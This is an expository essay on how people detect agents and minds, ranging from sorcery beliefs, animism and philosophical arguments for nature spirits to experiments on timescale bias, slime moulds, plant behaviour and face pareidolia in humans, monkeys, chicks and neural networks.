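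The granary is a harder case for Willard and Russell-Wilks, because the Azande do know a simpler cause. Planer and Sterelny make the same point with a man who dies of snakebite. His neighbours know that venom kills, but they ask why the snake was there just as he walked by. Planer and Sterelny conclude that ignorance of causes cannot explain belief in sorcery. This goes slightly too far, since what the Azande know about termites doesn't explain why the granary collapsed when it did. People may appeal to an agent because they cannot otherwise explain the timing, even when they understand the mechanism.

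Research in south-western Madagascar supports this view. In *Ecological and cosmological coexistence thinking in a hypervariable environment*, farmers, foragers and fishers gave different but compatible sets of causes in answer to different kinds of question. Their supernatural causes included agents, such as ancestors, but also non-agents, such as an astrological calendar, which neither thinks nor pursues goals. People can therefore explain bad luck without attributing it to an agent.

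Blaming misfortune on an agent can do great harm. The anthropologist Bruce Knauft estimated that about a third of adult deaths among the Gebusi of Papua New Guinea were violent, and that sorcery accusations led to somewhat more than half of these. That is at least one adult death in six. Executions could also provoke the victim's relatives to kill in return, so the accusers were at risk too. If this was typical of societies without effective police, as Planer and Sterelny suggest, selection should have worked against belief in sorcery.

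Planer and Sterelny think belief in harmful magic survives partly because specialists in magic benefit from it. In one Gebusi case, a man died alone in the forest, and his wife was the obvious suspect because they had often quarrelled. A specialist examined the scene and blamed unknown outsiders, and the widow later provided him with sexual services. Planer and Sterelny suggest that people first came to believe in healers who could act through spirits, and that specialists then extended this belief to harmful magic. If so, no agency detector is needed to explain why people blame human sorcerers. Planer and Sterelny acknowledge that their account does not explain why everyone else accepts the specialists' claims.

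### A different standard for agents

Two people who mean different things by "communicate" can disagree about whether a plant communicates without either having misperceived it. bethany ojalehto, Douglas Medin and Salino García studied this kind of disagreement with the Ngöbe, an Indigenous people of Panama, many of whom live by farming and fishing. In the larger of two experiments in *Grounding principles for inferring agency* (2017), 24 Ngöbe adults and 35 students at an American university looked at photographs of 14 things and ranked the things by how far each could communicate, remember, behave morally, and feel hunger, pain and fear. Participants could leave out anything they thought lacked an ability. The table shows how often they included each kind of thing.

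| | Ngöbe adults | US students |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95% | 99% |
| Animals | 98% | 98% |
| Plants | 70% | 39% |
| Sun, ocean and rocks | 31% | 4% |
| Robot and computer | 15% | 24% |
| Tote bag | 7% | 0% |

The Ngöbe counted machines as agents somewhat less often than the students did, so a greater readiness to say yes does not explain the difference between the groups. The Ngöbe also ranked the sun, ocean and rocks above the machines on average, while the students ranked the machines higher. In signal detection terms, a lower cut-off lets more things count as agents but cannot reverse their order. The two groups were therefore probably using different evidence, or giving it different weight.

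The participants' explanations support this. In the smaller experiment, with 11 people in each group, the Ngöbe referred more often to directed behaviour and the students more often to consciousness. Many Ngöbe accepted barking as enough evidence that a dog communicates, while students often wanted to know whether the dog meant to convey something.

The Ngöbe standard is close to the broad definition of an agent, and the students' standard is closer to Barrett's. The Ngöbe may well be right about many plants by the broad definition, depending on the biology of plant behaviour, but they are probably wrong about the sun. One participant said that it "has the thought to light the world", but the sun would shine the same way if there were no world to light. Like the rock in the pipe, it has an effect without adjusting to achieve it. The difference in standards therefore explains some disagreements,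 but it doesn't make every answer correct.

A test of the wording gave less clear results. For example, half of the participants judged whether things could feel hunger, and the other half judged whether they could feel hunger for food or nutrients. ojalehto and colleagues expected the longer wording to suit the Ngöbe because it presents hunger as a relation between a thing and its surroundings. Average inclusion among the Ngöbe rose from 46 to 60 per cent, and the students' answers did not change. But the Ngöbe also became more likely to include the machines and the tote bag, while the increase for plants was not statistically significant. The new wording may therefore have made them more willing to say yes in general.

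The Ngöbe also differed among themselves. When the researchers grouped participants by their answers alone, 31 of the 35 American university students fell into one group, along with 8 of the 22 Ngöbe in that analysis. The other 14 Ngöbe formed most of the second group, and those with less schooling agreed more closely with its shared view. School lessons in biology could therefore explain part of the difference between the Ngöbe and the students.

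The French anthropologist Philippe Descola explains such differences by whether people think other beings resemble them in inner life and in body. In *Beyond Nature and Culture* (2005) he calls a society animist if people think other beings have an inner life like their own but a different kind of body. The modern Western view, which he calls naturalism, is the reverse, since it holds that all bodies consist of the same matter but only humans have a human kind of mind. In totemism people think both are similar, and in analogism they think both are different. Descola had lived with the Achuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, whose women treat the plants in their gardens as children and whose hunters treat game animals as brothers-in-law.

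On this view, an Achuar hunter and a biologist could agree about everything a monkey does and still disagree about what it is. Descola's scheme describes this difference well but does not show which of them is right. It also works better for whole kinds of being than for individuals. The Ojibwe thought one stone was a person and a similar stone beside it was not, so a general rule about the bodies and inner lives of stones does not describe their view.

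People can treat other beings as persons without being friendly to them. In *Forest Cosmo-Politics and the Agency of Plants* (2026), Monika Kujawska describes how the Asháninka of Peru see the forest as a place where humans, animals and spirits manipulate and prey on one another, and where plants are vital allies. The Asháninka therefore have practical reasons to care which beings are agents, which makes it less likely that their animism is only a polite way of speaking about nature.

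### What universality and variation imply

If a universal bias produces animism, we might expect to find animism everywhere. Peoples, Duda and Marlowe (2016), in *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion*, coded 33 hunter-gatherer societies for animism and six other religious traits. All 33 had animism, while 79 per cent believed in an afterlife and 15 per cent in a creator god active in human affairs. The researchers then used a statistical model, with a family tree of the societies built from genetic and linguistic research, to estimate which traits their last common ancestors had. The model gave a likelihood of 0.99 that those ancestors had animism.

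The finding that the societies' common ancestors were animist adds little to the finding that all 33 societies were. When every society in a tree has a trait, a model of this kind will almost inevitably assign it to their common ancestor. The pattern would look the same if each society had developed animism separately, because of a shared bias or because hunters everywhere must anticipate what animals will do. Peoples and colleagues regard animism as a by-product of the ability to attribute intentions, but their tree does not test this.

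The 33 cases also do not prove that animism is universal. Even if these societies were a random sample, as many as 9 per cent of hunter-gatherer societies could lack animism and it would not be surprising to find it in all 33. *Food storage facilitates professional religious specialization in hunter–gatherer societies* warns that recent hunter-gatherers may also differ from ancient ones. Another problem is that Peoples and colleagues define animism as the belief that all natural things have intentions or a vital force and can influence human lives. The old Ojibwe man would not strictly qualify, because he thought that most stones were not alive.

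A universal bias could exist even though societies vary, because people everywhere might be equally quick to suspect an agent but learn to keep different suspicions. The variation does count against a bias so strong that it determines what people believe about the sun or a tree regardless of what they have learned. The review *Do (We Think That) Plants Have Agency?* finds that cultures and languages differ substantially in whether they treat plants as agents, and that nobody yet knows whether universal biases affect this.

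In their experiments with the Ngöbe, ojalehto and colleagues studied which abilities people attribute to a thing once they have detected agency, not how readily they detect it. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people in one society have a lower threshold for detecting agents than people in another. The same limit applies to Fox's suggestion that culture teaches people when to lean towards belief or doubt. He would expect beliefs to differ between societies, but those differences do not show that the threshold differs too.

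Planer and Sterelny think the habit of blaming agents for misfortune must be fairly easy to lose, because people in large modern societies have it much less. They cite a 2017 survey in which as many as 70 per cent of British adults were unwilling to walk under a ladder. Few of these people would blame a relative's death on a neighbour's magic. So if everyone has a bias towards agents, it can have little influence on how people explain a death, even when they hold other superstitions.

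### Philosophical defences of animism

Most of the theories discussed so far try to explain animism without assuming that its spirits exist, but the philosopher Tiddy Smith argues that they might. In *The Common Consent Argument for the Existence of Nature Spirits* (2020), he revives an old argument for God, that a belief shared by so many peoples is probably true. He thinks it works better for nature spirits because belief in one God spread largely through conquest and missionaries, whereas peoples who had no contact with each other came to believe in spirits of rivers, trees and mountains.

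The argument depends on whether these peoples reached their beliefs independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone puts the odds against nature spirits at 1,000 to 1 and thinks a society is twice as likely to believe in them if they exist as if they don't. If ten societies came to the belief independently, the odds in favour double ten times, a factor of 1,024, which makes the existence of spirits about as likely as not. If all ten inherited the belief from the same ancestors, the odds double only once, and the probability rises to about 0.2 per cent.

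The family tree from Peoples and colleagues is therefore a problem for Smith, since it suggests that animism may have been inherited. Even if it was not, a bias like the one Guthrie proposes would lead isolated societies to the same mistake, because their members have similar brains. This second objection depends on such a bias existing, and the experiments have provided little evidence that it does.

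Belief in sorcery is a more direct problem for Smith's argument. Planer and Sterelny estimate that the ancestors of the Azande and the Gebusi last belonged to the same community at least 80,000 years ago, and they infer that the two peoples' similar beliefs about harmful magic arose separately. If common consent is good evidence for river spirits, it should also be good evidence that jealous neighbours can kill by magic. Smith could accept this, or he could argue that sorcery has been tested and found not to work, but then he would need to explain why the same tests do not count against spirits.

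In *The Epistemology of Spirit Beliefs* (2023), Hans Van Eyghen bases his argument on experience rather than agreement. He argues that people who seem to perceive a spirit can be justified in believing in it unless they have sufficient reason to doubt the experience, and that current theories in cognitive science and evolutionary biology do not provide such a reason. Explaining how the brain produces an experience of a spirit does not show that no spirit was there, since the brain also produces our experience of trees.

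This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a psychological explanation as a refutation. But people can check their experience of a tree by touching it or asking a passer-by, and such checks would expose many mistakes. It is less clear how John Duck could have found out that the boulder had not answered him. The Gebusi had a kind of check for sorcery, but it was dangerously unreliable. They handled corpses during funeral rites, and if fluid from a corpse marked a suspect, they took the mark as proof of guilt. The mourners did see the mark, but anyone who knows how bodies decay in the tropics has good reason to reject their conclusion.

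## Agents that people fail to notice

If the boulder in the potato patch could not answer, John Duck detected an agent that wasn't there. People can also miss an agent that is there. Asking people about this error doesn't help, because nobody can list the agents they have overlooked. Researchers can get some evidence of it by changing something that should make no difference, such as the speed of a film, and seeing whether people's judgements change.

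### Minds at walking pace

In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) tested the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that people attribute minds most readily to things that move at about human speed. They first asked 240 people to rate how fast various things move and how much each appears to have a mind, by marking lines 115 millimetres long. The table shows the average marks for humans, three plants and a rock.

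| | Speed (mm) | Mind (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 68 | 108 |
| Venus flytrap | 40 | 32 |
| Vine | 20 | 18 |
| Sunflower | 23 | 11 |
| Rock | 13 | 6 |

People rated a sunflower only slightly higher than a rock for having a mind. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a plant could pursue goals without having a mind. Among the animals, people gave the highest ratings to those whose speed seemed closest to a human's. A curve that peaked at middling speeds explained 37 per cent of the variation in ratings, while a straight line explained 6 per cent. Brain weight didn't predict the ratings.

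Because people already have opinions about sloths and hummingbirds, Morewedge and colleagues used things their participants had never seen. They showed 63 students nine short films of robots, moving shapes and plastic figures. At medium speed, the movements roughly matched an adult's walking pace. The slow versions ran at 7 to 45 per cent of that speed, and the fast versions at 2.5 to 8 times. Students rated consciousness, intention, thought and intelligence highest at medium speed. The actions were the same in every version, so the difference must have come from the speed or from side effects of changing it, such as jerkier movement.

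The last experiment avoided those side effects. In a cartoon, a purple blob oozed down a street and ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob was identical in all three versions, but the people in the background moved at the blob's speed, a third of its speed or 3.3 times its speed. The 94 participants attributed the most mind to the blob when the people moved at the same speed as it did. The effect was small, explaining about 4 per cent of the variation, and only borderline significant.

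Morewedge and colleagues also found the pattern with films of real pedestrians, but Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) explain that result differently in *Timescale Halo*. They pointed out that "intelligent" and "competent" are compliments. If people who walk at a normal pace seem to have more of a mind, they should also seem more deceptive and scheming, because scheming takes thought. The 96 students in their main study rated normal walkers higher than slow or fast ones on good traits (4.59, against 4.24 and 4.12) but lower on bad traits (3.92, against 4.21 and 4.46), so they seem to have liked the normal walkers more rather than seen more mind in them. People already recognise pedestrians as agents, and Hernandez and colleagues didn't test robots or blobs, so the evidence that people overlook minds in things that move at unusual speeds comes mainly from the experiments with unfamiliar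 things.

### A slime mould in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei that can spread over 900 square centimetres. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023), it crawls at up to 5 centimetres an hour. A person walks nearly 100,000 times as fast. In one experiment, a slime mould connected pieces of food arranged like the railway stations around Tokyo, and its network was about as efficient as the real railway. This took about 26 hours, which would last about one second in a film sped up to show the slime mould moving at walking pace.

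Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let a slime mould fill a maze with four possible routes between two pieces of food, in the experiment that made the organism famous (*Intelligence*, 2000). The mould withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes until one tube remained, along the shortest route.

Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, showed that a simple rule can produce this result. Fluid flows back and forth through the cell's tubes. Tubes that carry a lot of it widen, and tubes that carry little shrink. In the simplest version of the model, with units chosen to remove the constants,

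flow = (*D* / *L*) × pressure difference

rate of change of *D* = flow^*μ* − *D*

where *L* is the length of a tube, *D* is how easily fluid passes through it, and *μ* is how sharply widening depends on flow. If two tubes connect the same two points, the pressure difference is the same for both, so the shorter one carries more fluid at first. It widens, takes flow from the longer one, and widens further.

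When *μ* was 1, only the shortest route remained at the end of every simulation, even though the alternatives at the two forks were just 7 and 5 per cent longer. When *μ* was higher, a longer route could remain instead if its tubes started out thicker. When *μ* was lower, all the routes remained.

No part of the cell needs a map of the maze or has to compare routes. That doesn't rule out agency, since a mouse's brain also consists of cells that follow local rules. But solving one maze is weak evidence of a goal, because running water also deepens the channel that carries most of it, and a stream isn't trying to reach the sea.

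Slime moulds respond to changing circumstances in ways a stream does not, which is better evidence of agency. Reid and a colleague gave slime moulds a maze with more than 32,000 routes. The slime moulds often built longer paths than necessary, but when the researchers altered the maze, many withdrew completely, flowed back in and built new networks whose paths were always as short as possible. Slime moulds also avoid light, and they choose poor food in the dark over richer food in the light unless the richer food is at least five times as concentrated. In another experiment, after three exposures to cold, dry air at regular intervals, they slowed down when the next was due, even if it didn't come.

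Some of the other evidence is weaker. In certain mazes, a slime mould can reach the food just by following the chemical trail from it. It also avoids its own slime, which helps it in simple mazes but traps it in complicated ones, where it must backtrack out of a dead end. One team found that slime moulds became used to salt after long exposure, while another found that repeated exposure made them avoid it more. Even so, an organism that seeks food and changes its route when the maze changes fits the broad definition of an agent fairly well.

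### Plants and regrowing bodies

A plant shoot bends towards light because a hormone, auxin, collects on its shaded side and makes the cells there lengthen more. If someone turns the pot round, the shoot bends back the other way. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that a time-lapse film could make plants look as if they wanted sunlight. That might show viewers an agent they had missed, but it might also create a false alarm, since spreading frost could also look purposeful at the right speed. A fair test would include time-lapse films of both plants and frost.

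Groups of cells can also correct their course. When a researcher cuts up a flatworm, each piece regrows into a complete worm. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin reported that tadpoles with misplaced jaws and gill arches largely corrected them over several months. The misplaced parts moved along paths they don't follow in normal development, so the tissue was not just repeating a fixed series of steps.

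Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, argues that people are poorly equipped to recognise this kind of goal-directedness. He defines intelligence as skill in reaching a desirable state within any range of possibilities. For a mouse, these may be the positions in a room, and for a flatworm fragment, the shapes a body can have. People have a lifetime of practice at watching bodies move through rooms but almost none at watching tissue change shape. Their estimates of a system's intelligence therefore depend as much on their own limits as on the system.

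Levin's remedy is to find out by experiment which way of changing a system's behaviour takes the least knowledge and effort. Someone has to alter a mechanical clock's parts to change what it does, but can change what a thermostat does by resetting the target temperature, without knowing how the heating works. A trainer can change an animal's behaviour with rewards, and a person may change course after hearing a good argument. Observers can overestimate a system, for example by crediting a thermostat with hopes, which doesn't help anyone predict it. They can also underestimate one. If they treat a rat as clockwork, they give up training, which is an easy way to change its behaviour.

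The flatworms and tadpoles support Levin's claim that cells can pursue a goal in this sense. There is less evidence for his claim about human observers, because he infers their blindness from how they usually classify things and doesn't measure it. The experiments on speed come closest to measuring it, but they tested only one kind of unfamiliarity.

### Regulation and agency

Many biologists think such descriptions go too far. The plant biologist Lincoln Taiz and colleagues argued in 2019 that plants neither have nor need consciousness. Levin could accept this, since an agent need not be conscious. A more direct objection is that regulation is not agency. On this view, a shoot that bends towards light is carrying out an evolved response, much as a body sweats when it is hot. It neither represents the light as a goal nor chooses whether to bend.

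Both sides agree that the shoot bends, that the slime mould's tubes widen with flow and that the flatworm grows a new head. *On Having No Head* describes the slime mould's growth as decision-making and computation, but a critic could accept every observation behind that description and still call the growth purely mechanical. The two sides disagree about whether correcting course towards an outcome is enough for agency, or whether an agent must also represent the outcome. Under the broader definition, plants are agents, but so are thermostats. Anyone who finds it absurd to call a thermostat an agent has a reason to want a stricter definition.

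In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) propose judging descriptions of this kind by whether experiments can test them and whether they lead to new discoveries, rather than by existing linguistic categories. This is a good answer to anyone who rules out goals in plants without investigating. But experiments can show only that attributing goals to a plant helps to predict its behaviour. They cannot settle whether everything that can be predicted this way should be called an agent. Formal criteria for agency may narrow the disagreement.

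Some factual questions remain open, such as whether slime moulds really get used to salt. Believing that plants never respond to their surroundings counts as under-detection, but a botanist who knows exactly how a shoot bends and calls it regulation rather than agency hasn't missed anything. The American students who credited plants with fewer abilities than the Ngöbe did may not have missed anything either.

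### Minds that people would rather not see

People may also play down an animal's mind because recognising it would be uncomfortable. Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, asked 63 meat-eating students how far 32 animals had capacities such as fear, memory and planning, and whether they would eat each one. The more willing they were to eat an animal, the less mind they thought it had (correlation −0.42). This alone doesn't show that they were playing down animals' minds, because people might avoid eating animals that they believe have minds, and prawns and snails probably do have simpler minds than dogs.

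In another experiment, 66 meat eaters rated a cow and a sheep, one described as moving to another paddock and the other as going to slaughter. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.30 for the grazing animal and 4.08 for the food animal. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated both studies with 959 people and found the same patterns, with a slightly smaller difference between the grazing animal (4.81) and the food animal (4.66).

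In both versions of the cow and sheep experiment, people always rated the grazing animal first, so ratings may have fallen because they were answering the same questions again. The remaining experiment by Bastian and colleagues controls for this. They had 120 people rate a cow or a sheep, write an essay about where meat comes from, and then rate the other animal. Ratings hardly changed among those who expected to eat an apple afterwards (from 4.40 to 4.38), but fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those who expected to eat beef or lamb, which was on the table in front of them. Neither repetition nor thinking about meat production can explain that difference. This experiment is the best evidence for motivated denial in these studies, but Jacobs and colleagues did not attempt to replicate it.

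What someone plans to eat doesn't affect what a cow can feel, so the ratings can't all be accurate. But the studies don't show which ratings are wrong, and the changes are small. The participants also recognised that a cow is an agent but denied it some of its mental capacities, which is a different error from missing an agent altogether.

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to recognise humanlike traits that other animals have. He thought that scientists who worried only about anthropomorphism were prone to this refusal. He argued that when two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is usually that similar mental processes cause the behaviour. This is a strong argument for chimpanzees, but it gives little support to claims about slime moulds, which are only very distantly related to humans.

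### Removing some agents and adding others

If people make both errors, a more accurate learner would recognize agents that people miss as well as reject things they mistake for agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone judges 100 things that look or move like people and 100 that don't, and that each group contains 20 agents. In the first group, they report all 20 agents and 10 things that aren't agents. In the second, they report only 5 things, all of them agents. Correcting the 10 false alarms and 15 misses would increase the number of things they report from 35 to 40.

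To reduce both false alarms and misses, observers have to rely less on whether a thing looks human or moves at a human pace, and more on whether it changes what it does when something blocks its way. Being more cautious about identifying things as agents would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

The number of agents the learner would add depends partly on what it needs to predict. The rule that each piece of a flatworm regrows what it lacks applies even to cuts that nobody has tried, while a list of what every cell does would be enormous. The learner therefore has a reason to treat the fragment as goal-directed. It has less reason to group the fragment with mice, because knowing that mice can learn to avoid traps does not help it predict what flatworm pieces will do.

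### Danger or familiarity

Error management theory can explain errors in both directions if the harm from a miss depends on what people miss. A hiker who overlooks a bear may die, but overlooking a slime mould does no harm. Selection would then not have favoured noticing slime moulds. Morewedge and colleagues explain the effect of speed similarly. They argue that inferring the mental state of something very fast is useless because nobody can catch or avoid it, so a fixed reaction such as playing dead works better, and that very slow things are so easy to escape that their intentions hardly matter.

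They also suggest that people use themselves as the model for other minds, so whatever moves as they do seems more likely to have one. The findings on the cartoon blob fit this explanation somewhat better. When the people around it moved at a third of its speed, it should have been more of a threat to them, yet viewers attributed less mind to it than when everyone moved at the same pace. Urquiza Haas and Kotrschal (2015) report that people attribute more human mental states to animals that more closely resemble humans in body and behaviour. This fits the familiarity explanation well, but danger could still have a separate influence.

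The two explanations may apply to different judgements. Danger may explain how quickly a swimmer reacts to a shark's fin, and familiarity may explain how rich a mind the swimmer later attributes to the shark. Neither explains why people rate the minds of cows and sheep lower when they are about to eat one, and the simplest explanation for this is that they want to enjoy their meal.

An experiment could separate the effects of danger and familiarity on whether people notice an agent. Participants would watch unfamiliar machines that move at different speeds. Some machines would take money from them and change course when blocked, while others would drift aimlessly. If danger matters more, participants with enough time to watch should learn to spot the slow machines that take money about as well as those that do so at walking pace. If familiarity matters more, they should keep missing the slow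 ones even as they lose money to them.

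## Comparisons with animals and neural networks

Experimenters can change what people fear or expect, but not their evolutionary past. Other animals have different evolutionary pasts, and artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples, have none. If a network makes the same mistakes as people, the threat of predators may not be needed to explain those mistakes.

Most of these comparisons test for pareidolia, because researchers can show the same photograph of an electrical socket to a person, a monkey and a network. They are only indirect evidence about agency detection, since seeing a face in a socket is different from judging that the socket has goals.

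### Faces in noise and in peppers

In *Seeing Jesus in toast* (2014), Liu, Li and colleagues showed people (20 of them, according to CBS News) pictures of pure visual noise and told them that half contained faces or, in another part of the study, letters. Participants reported a face in 34 per cent of the pictures, according to HowStuffWorks' *Pareidolia*. When they did, the part of the visual cortex that responds to faces became more active.

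All of these reports were false alarms. But participants believed that half the pictures contained a face and reported one in only a third of them, so they were not especially inclined to say yes. They also saw letters that weren't there, even though overlooking a letter would not have exposed their ancestors to predators.

People also see faces in ordinary objects without anyone telling them to expect them. Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, used 32 photographs of objects with an illusory face, 32 of similar objects without one and 32 of human faces. A separate group rated, from 0 to 10, how easily they could see a face in each photograph. The average ratings were 6.27 for the illusory faces, 0.70 for the similar objects and 9.96 for the human faces.

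The researchers then recorded the magnetic fields produced by the brains of 22 people as they judged whether each photograph was tilted. About 160 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, illusory faces produced a response closer to that for human faces than similar objects did. By about 260 milliseconds, the response to illusory faces was similar to the response to the objects.

Wardle and colleagues conclude that the brain has a fast face detector, tuned broadly so that it misses few faces, even though this causes false alarms. Such a detector would resemble HADD, but the early response to illusory faces was only slightly face-like. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) reanalysed the recordings and found that even this early response was closer to the response to objects than to the response to human faces. Wardle and colleagues also point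 out that people go on seeing the face after the brain's response has become object-like. They see a face but know that it is a pepper, so they have no false belief to correct.

*A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* found that illusory faces had an advantage only away from the centre of gaze, where people cannot examine details. This provides some further support for fast detection. Expectation may matter more when people see faces in noise, which contains no object with face-like parts.

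### When noise looks like a face

Some of these mistakes depend more on the picture than on the observer. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, model an observer that reports a face whenever it finds a left eye, a right eye, a nose and a mouth in the right four places. Suppose that each kind of feature occurs at random, with an average of *λ* per place. The chance that a place contains exactly one of the right feature and none of the other three is *λ* × e^(−4*λ*), so the chance of a complete face is

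*λ*⁴ × e^(−16*λ*).

This probability is highest when *λ* is 0.25, at about 7 in 100,000. It falls to about 1 in 9 million when *λ* is 1, because a busy picture almost always has something in the wrong place. It is also low for a nearly blank picture, which has too few features to make a face.

Hamilton and colleagues asked people to count the faces in noise pictures of varying complexity, and ran computer face detectors on similar pictures. Both found the most faces at intermediate complexity. The model predicts this for any observer that looks for a particular arrangement of parts, whatever the observer's history. The similarity is therefore not evidence that people and detectors mistakenly find faces for the same reason.

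### Monkeys and illusory faces

In 2017, Jessica Taubert and colleagues tested whether five rhesus macaques see illusory faces in objects. According to Discover Magazine's *Even Monkeys See Faces in Things*, they showed the monkeys pairs of photographs drawn from 15 objects with illusory faces, 15 similar objects without them and 15 macaque faces. The monkeys looked longer at the illusory faces than at the ordinary objects, and concentrated on the "eyes" and "mouths". Taubert and colleagues concluded that macaques probably experience the same illusion as people. If they do, cartoons and fictional talking objects cannot fully explain why people see faces in things.

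However, the monkeys also looked longer at the illusory faces than at the real ones, which would be surprising if they had simply mistaken a pepper for a monkey. They may have found it odd that a pepper had a face, or just liked looking at round, dark spots.

Recordings from single sites in the brain make the second possibility more plausible. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) recorded from two brain regions containing face-responsive cells in eight macaques. These cells responded more to objects with illusory faces than to similar objects without them. But how face-like people found a picture explained at most about 2 per cent of the variation in the cells' responses to the illusory faces.

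The researchers then cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them, which kept the parts but destroyed their arrangement. People's average rating fell from 7.23 to 1.84 out of 10. The cells' preference for illusory faces fell much less, to 37 per cent of its original strength in one region and 57 per cent in the other. On their own, the quarters containing the "eyes" produced at least 75 per cent of the original preference, although people saw almost no face in them.

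Monkeys might therefore look at the "eyes" of a pepper without seeing a face. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it compared monkeys' cells with people's ratings, and single cells in a human brain might behave the same way. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* describes the evidence from other animals as mixed, with more recent work suggesting that the illusion is specific to humans. Tomonaga (2025), in *I’ve just seen a face*, distinguishes an automatic response to top-heavy patterns from an active search for faces. Earlier research suggests that chimpanzees have the automatic response, but it is unclear how far they also search for faces.

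### Chicks that approach a cat

Research on movement is more relevant to agency, and newly hatched chicks are useful subjects because experimenters can control everything they have seen. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them moving points of light, similar to the walking dots used in the experiments on frightened people. According to *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, the chicks could approach either the dots of a walking hen or a comparison display. In one comparison, a single frame of the hen moved rigidly up and down, and in another, the dots moved in arbitrary directions. The chicks preferred the walking hen.

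The chicks had never seen anything move, so they must have inherited this preference. This is the best evidence for Maij and van Elk's suggestion that natural selection can supply expectations about living things. *A spontaneous gravity prior* reports that chicks also prefer things that move upwards against gravity, and describes such preferences as priors that direct young animals' attention towards animate things. Researchers cannot predict all of these preferences. In *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*, the chicks did not show the expected preference for a shape that kept facing the same way, and the females preferred the alternative.

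The chicks' preference does not fit the usual explanation about predators, though. According to *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, they are as willing to approach the dots of a walking cat as those of a hen, and their preference for stuffed hens' heads extends to the head of a polecat. A false alarm can therefore lead a chick towards a predator. Vallortigara and colleagues think the preference helps a chick find something to imprint on, normally its mother.

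Error management theory could still explain the chicks' approach if failing to find their mother is even worse for them than approaching the wrong animal. But the theory's predictions of approach in chicks and flight in hikers would then depend on harms that nobody has measured. The experiment also provides no evidence of over-detection, because the chicks distinguished an animal's movement from other movement, as an accurate detector would.

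Jumping spiders can make a similar distinction between biological and other motion. De Agrò, Rößler and colleagues (2021) showed this using moving points of light in *Perception of biological motion by jumping spiders*. Before then, researchers had reported the ability only in vertebrates. De Agrò, Rößler and Shamble (2024) confirm the finding in a paper on how the spiders' eight eyes divide visual tasks.

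Spiders and people can use the same cue to recognise animals because both have jointed bodies. *Seeing life in the teeming world* explains that the distance between neighbouring joints, such as a wrist and an elbow, stays the same as an animal moves. Leaves in the wind rarely move like that. The cue therefore helps distinguish animals from other moving things, and very different animals may have come to use it because it works. It doesn't help detect a slime mould, which has no joints, so observers who rely on it may miss the same agents as well as detect the same ones.

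### Training a face detector

Researchers can change what a neural network has learned and see which mistakes follow. Hamilton and colleagues collected about 5,000 photographs of illusory faces and found that detectors trained to find human faces missed most of them. They then trained two detectors further on different kinds of picture. The table shows the detectors' average precision, a score that rewards finding the illusory faces a person had marked and penalises reporting faces elsewhere.

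| Further training | Smaller detector (MobileNet) | Larger detector (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Training on animal faces helped far more than training on more human ones. Hamilton and colleagues say that it closed about half of the gap between these detectors and ones trained on illusory faces. That is right for the larger detector, but the figure for the smaller one is about 29 per cent. The researchers did not give people the same test, so nobody knows how much of the gap between detectors and people the training on animal faces closed.

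They suggest that people see illusory faces partly because human ancestors had to recognise the faces of many animals, including predators. This evolutionary explanation differs from Guthrie's because it works even if misses and false alarms are equally harmful. An observer that has to recognise frogs, owls and leopards needs a broad idea of a face, and some peppers will fit it.

The detectors allow a rough comparison of the two explanations, because lowering the confidence at which a detector reports a face has the same effect as treating a miss as a more serious error. When Hamilton and colleagues counted faces in noise, they accepted any detection with a confidence above 10 per cent. If that confidence were an accurate probability, this would be the right threshold for an observer for whom missing a face was nine times as bad as imagining one. Yet detectors trained on human faces still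 did poorly on the photographs when the researchers lowered the threshold. In these detectors, broadening the category did more to produce pareidolia than lowering the threshold did.

### Which lessons produce the illusion

Gupta and Dobs trained five networks with the same architecture on different tasks, but trained none of them on illusory faces. They compared the networks' responses to Wardle's 96 photographs with the brain recordings. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each network relied on the "eyes" when it classified an illusory face as a face.

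| What the network learned to do | Highest correlation with brain recordings | Reliance on "eyes" |
|---|---|---|
| Identify individual faces and sort objects into kinds | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Sort objects into kinds | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Sort objects into kinds and detect faces | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Identify individual faces | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Identify individual faces and detect objects | 0.07 | 0.48 |

Learning to recognise faces was not enough to produce the illusion of seeing faces in objects. The two networks that learned to tell people apart but not to sort objects treated illusory faces almost entirely as objects, probably because they had learned details that only human faces have. The three that learned to sort objects matched the brain recordings better. Only the network that learned both tasks relied more on the "eyes" when it classified an image as a face than when it classified one as an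 object, as earlier research suggests people do.

Gupta and Dobs conclude that human pareidolia may come from being good at both sorting objects and identifying faces. The evidence that sorting objects matters is fairly strong. The evidence that identifying faces is also necessary is weaker, because adding that task did not improve the match with the brain recordings, and the result about eyes comes from 32 pictures.

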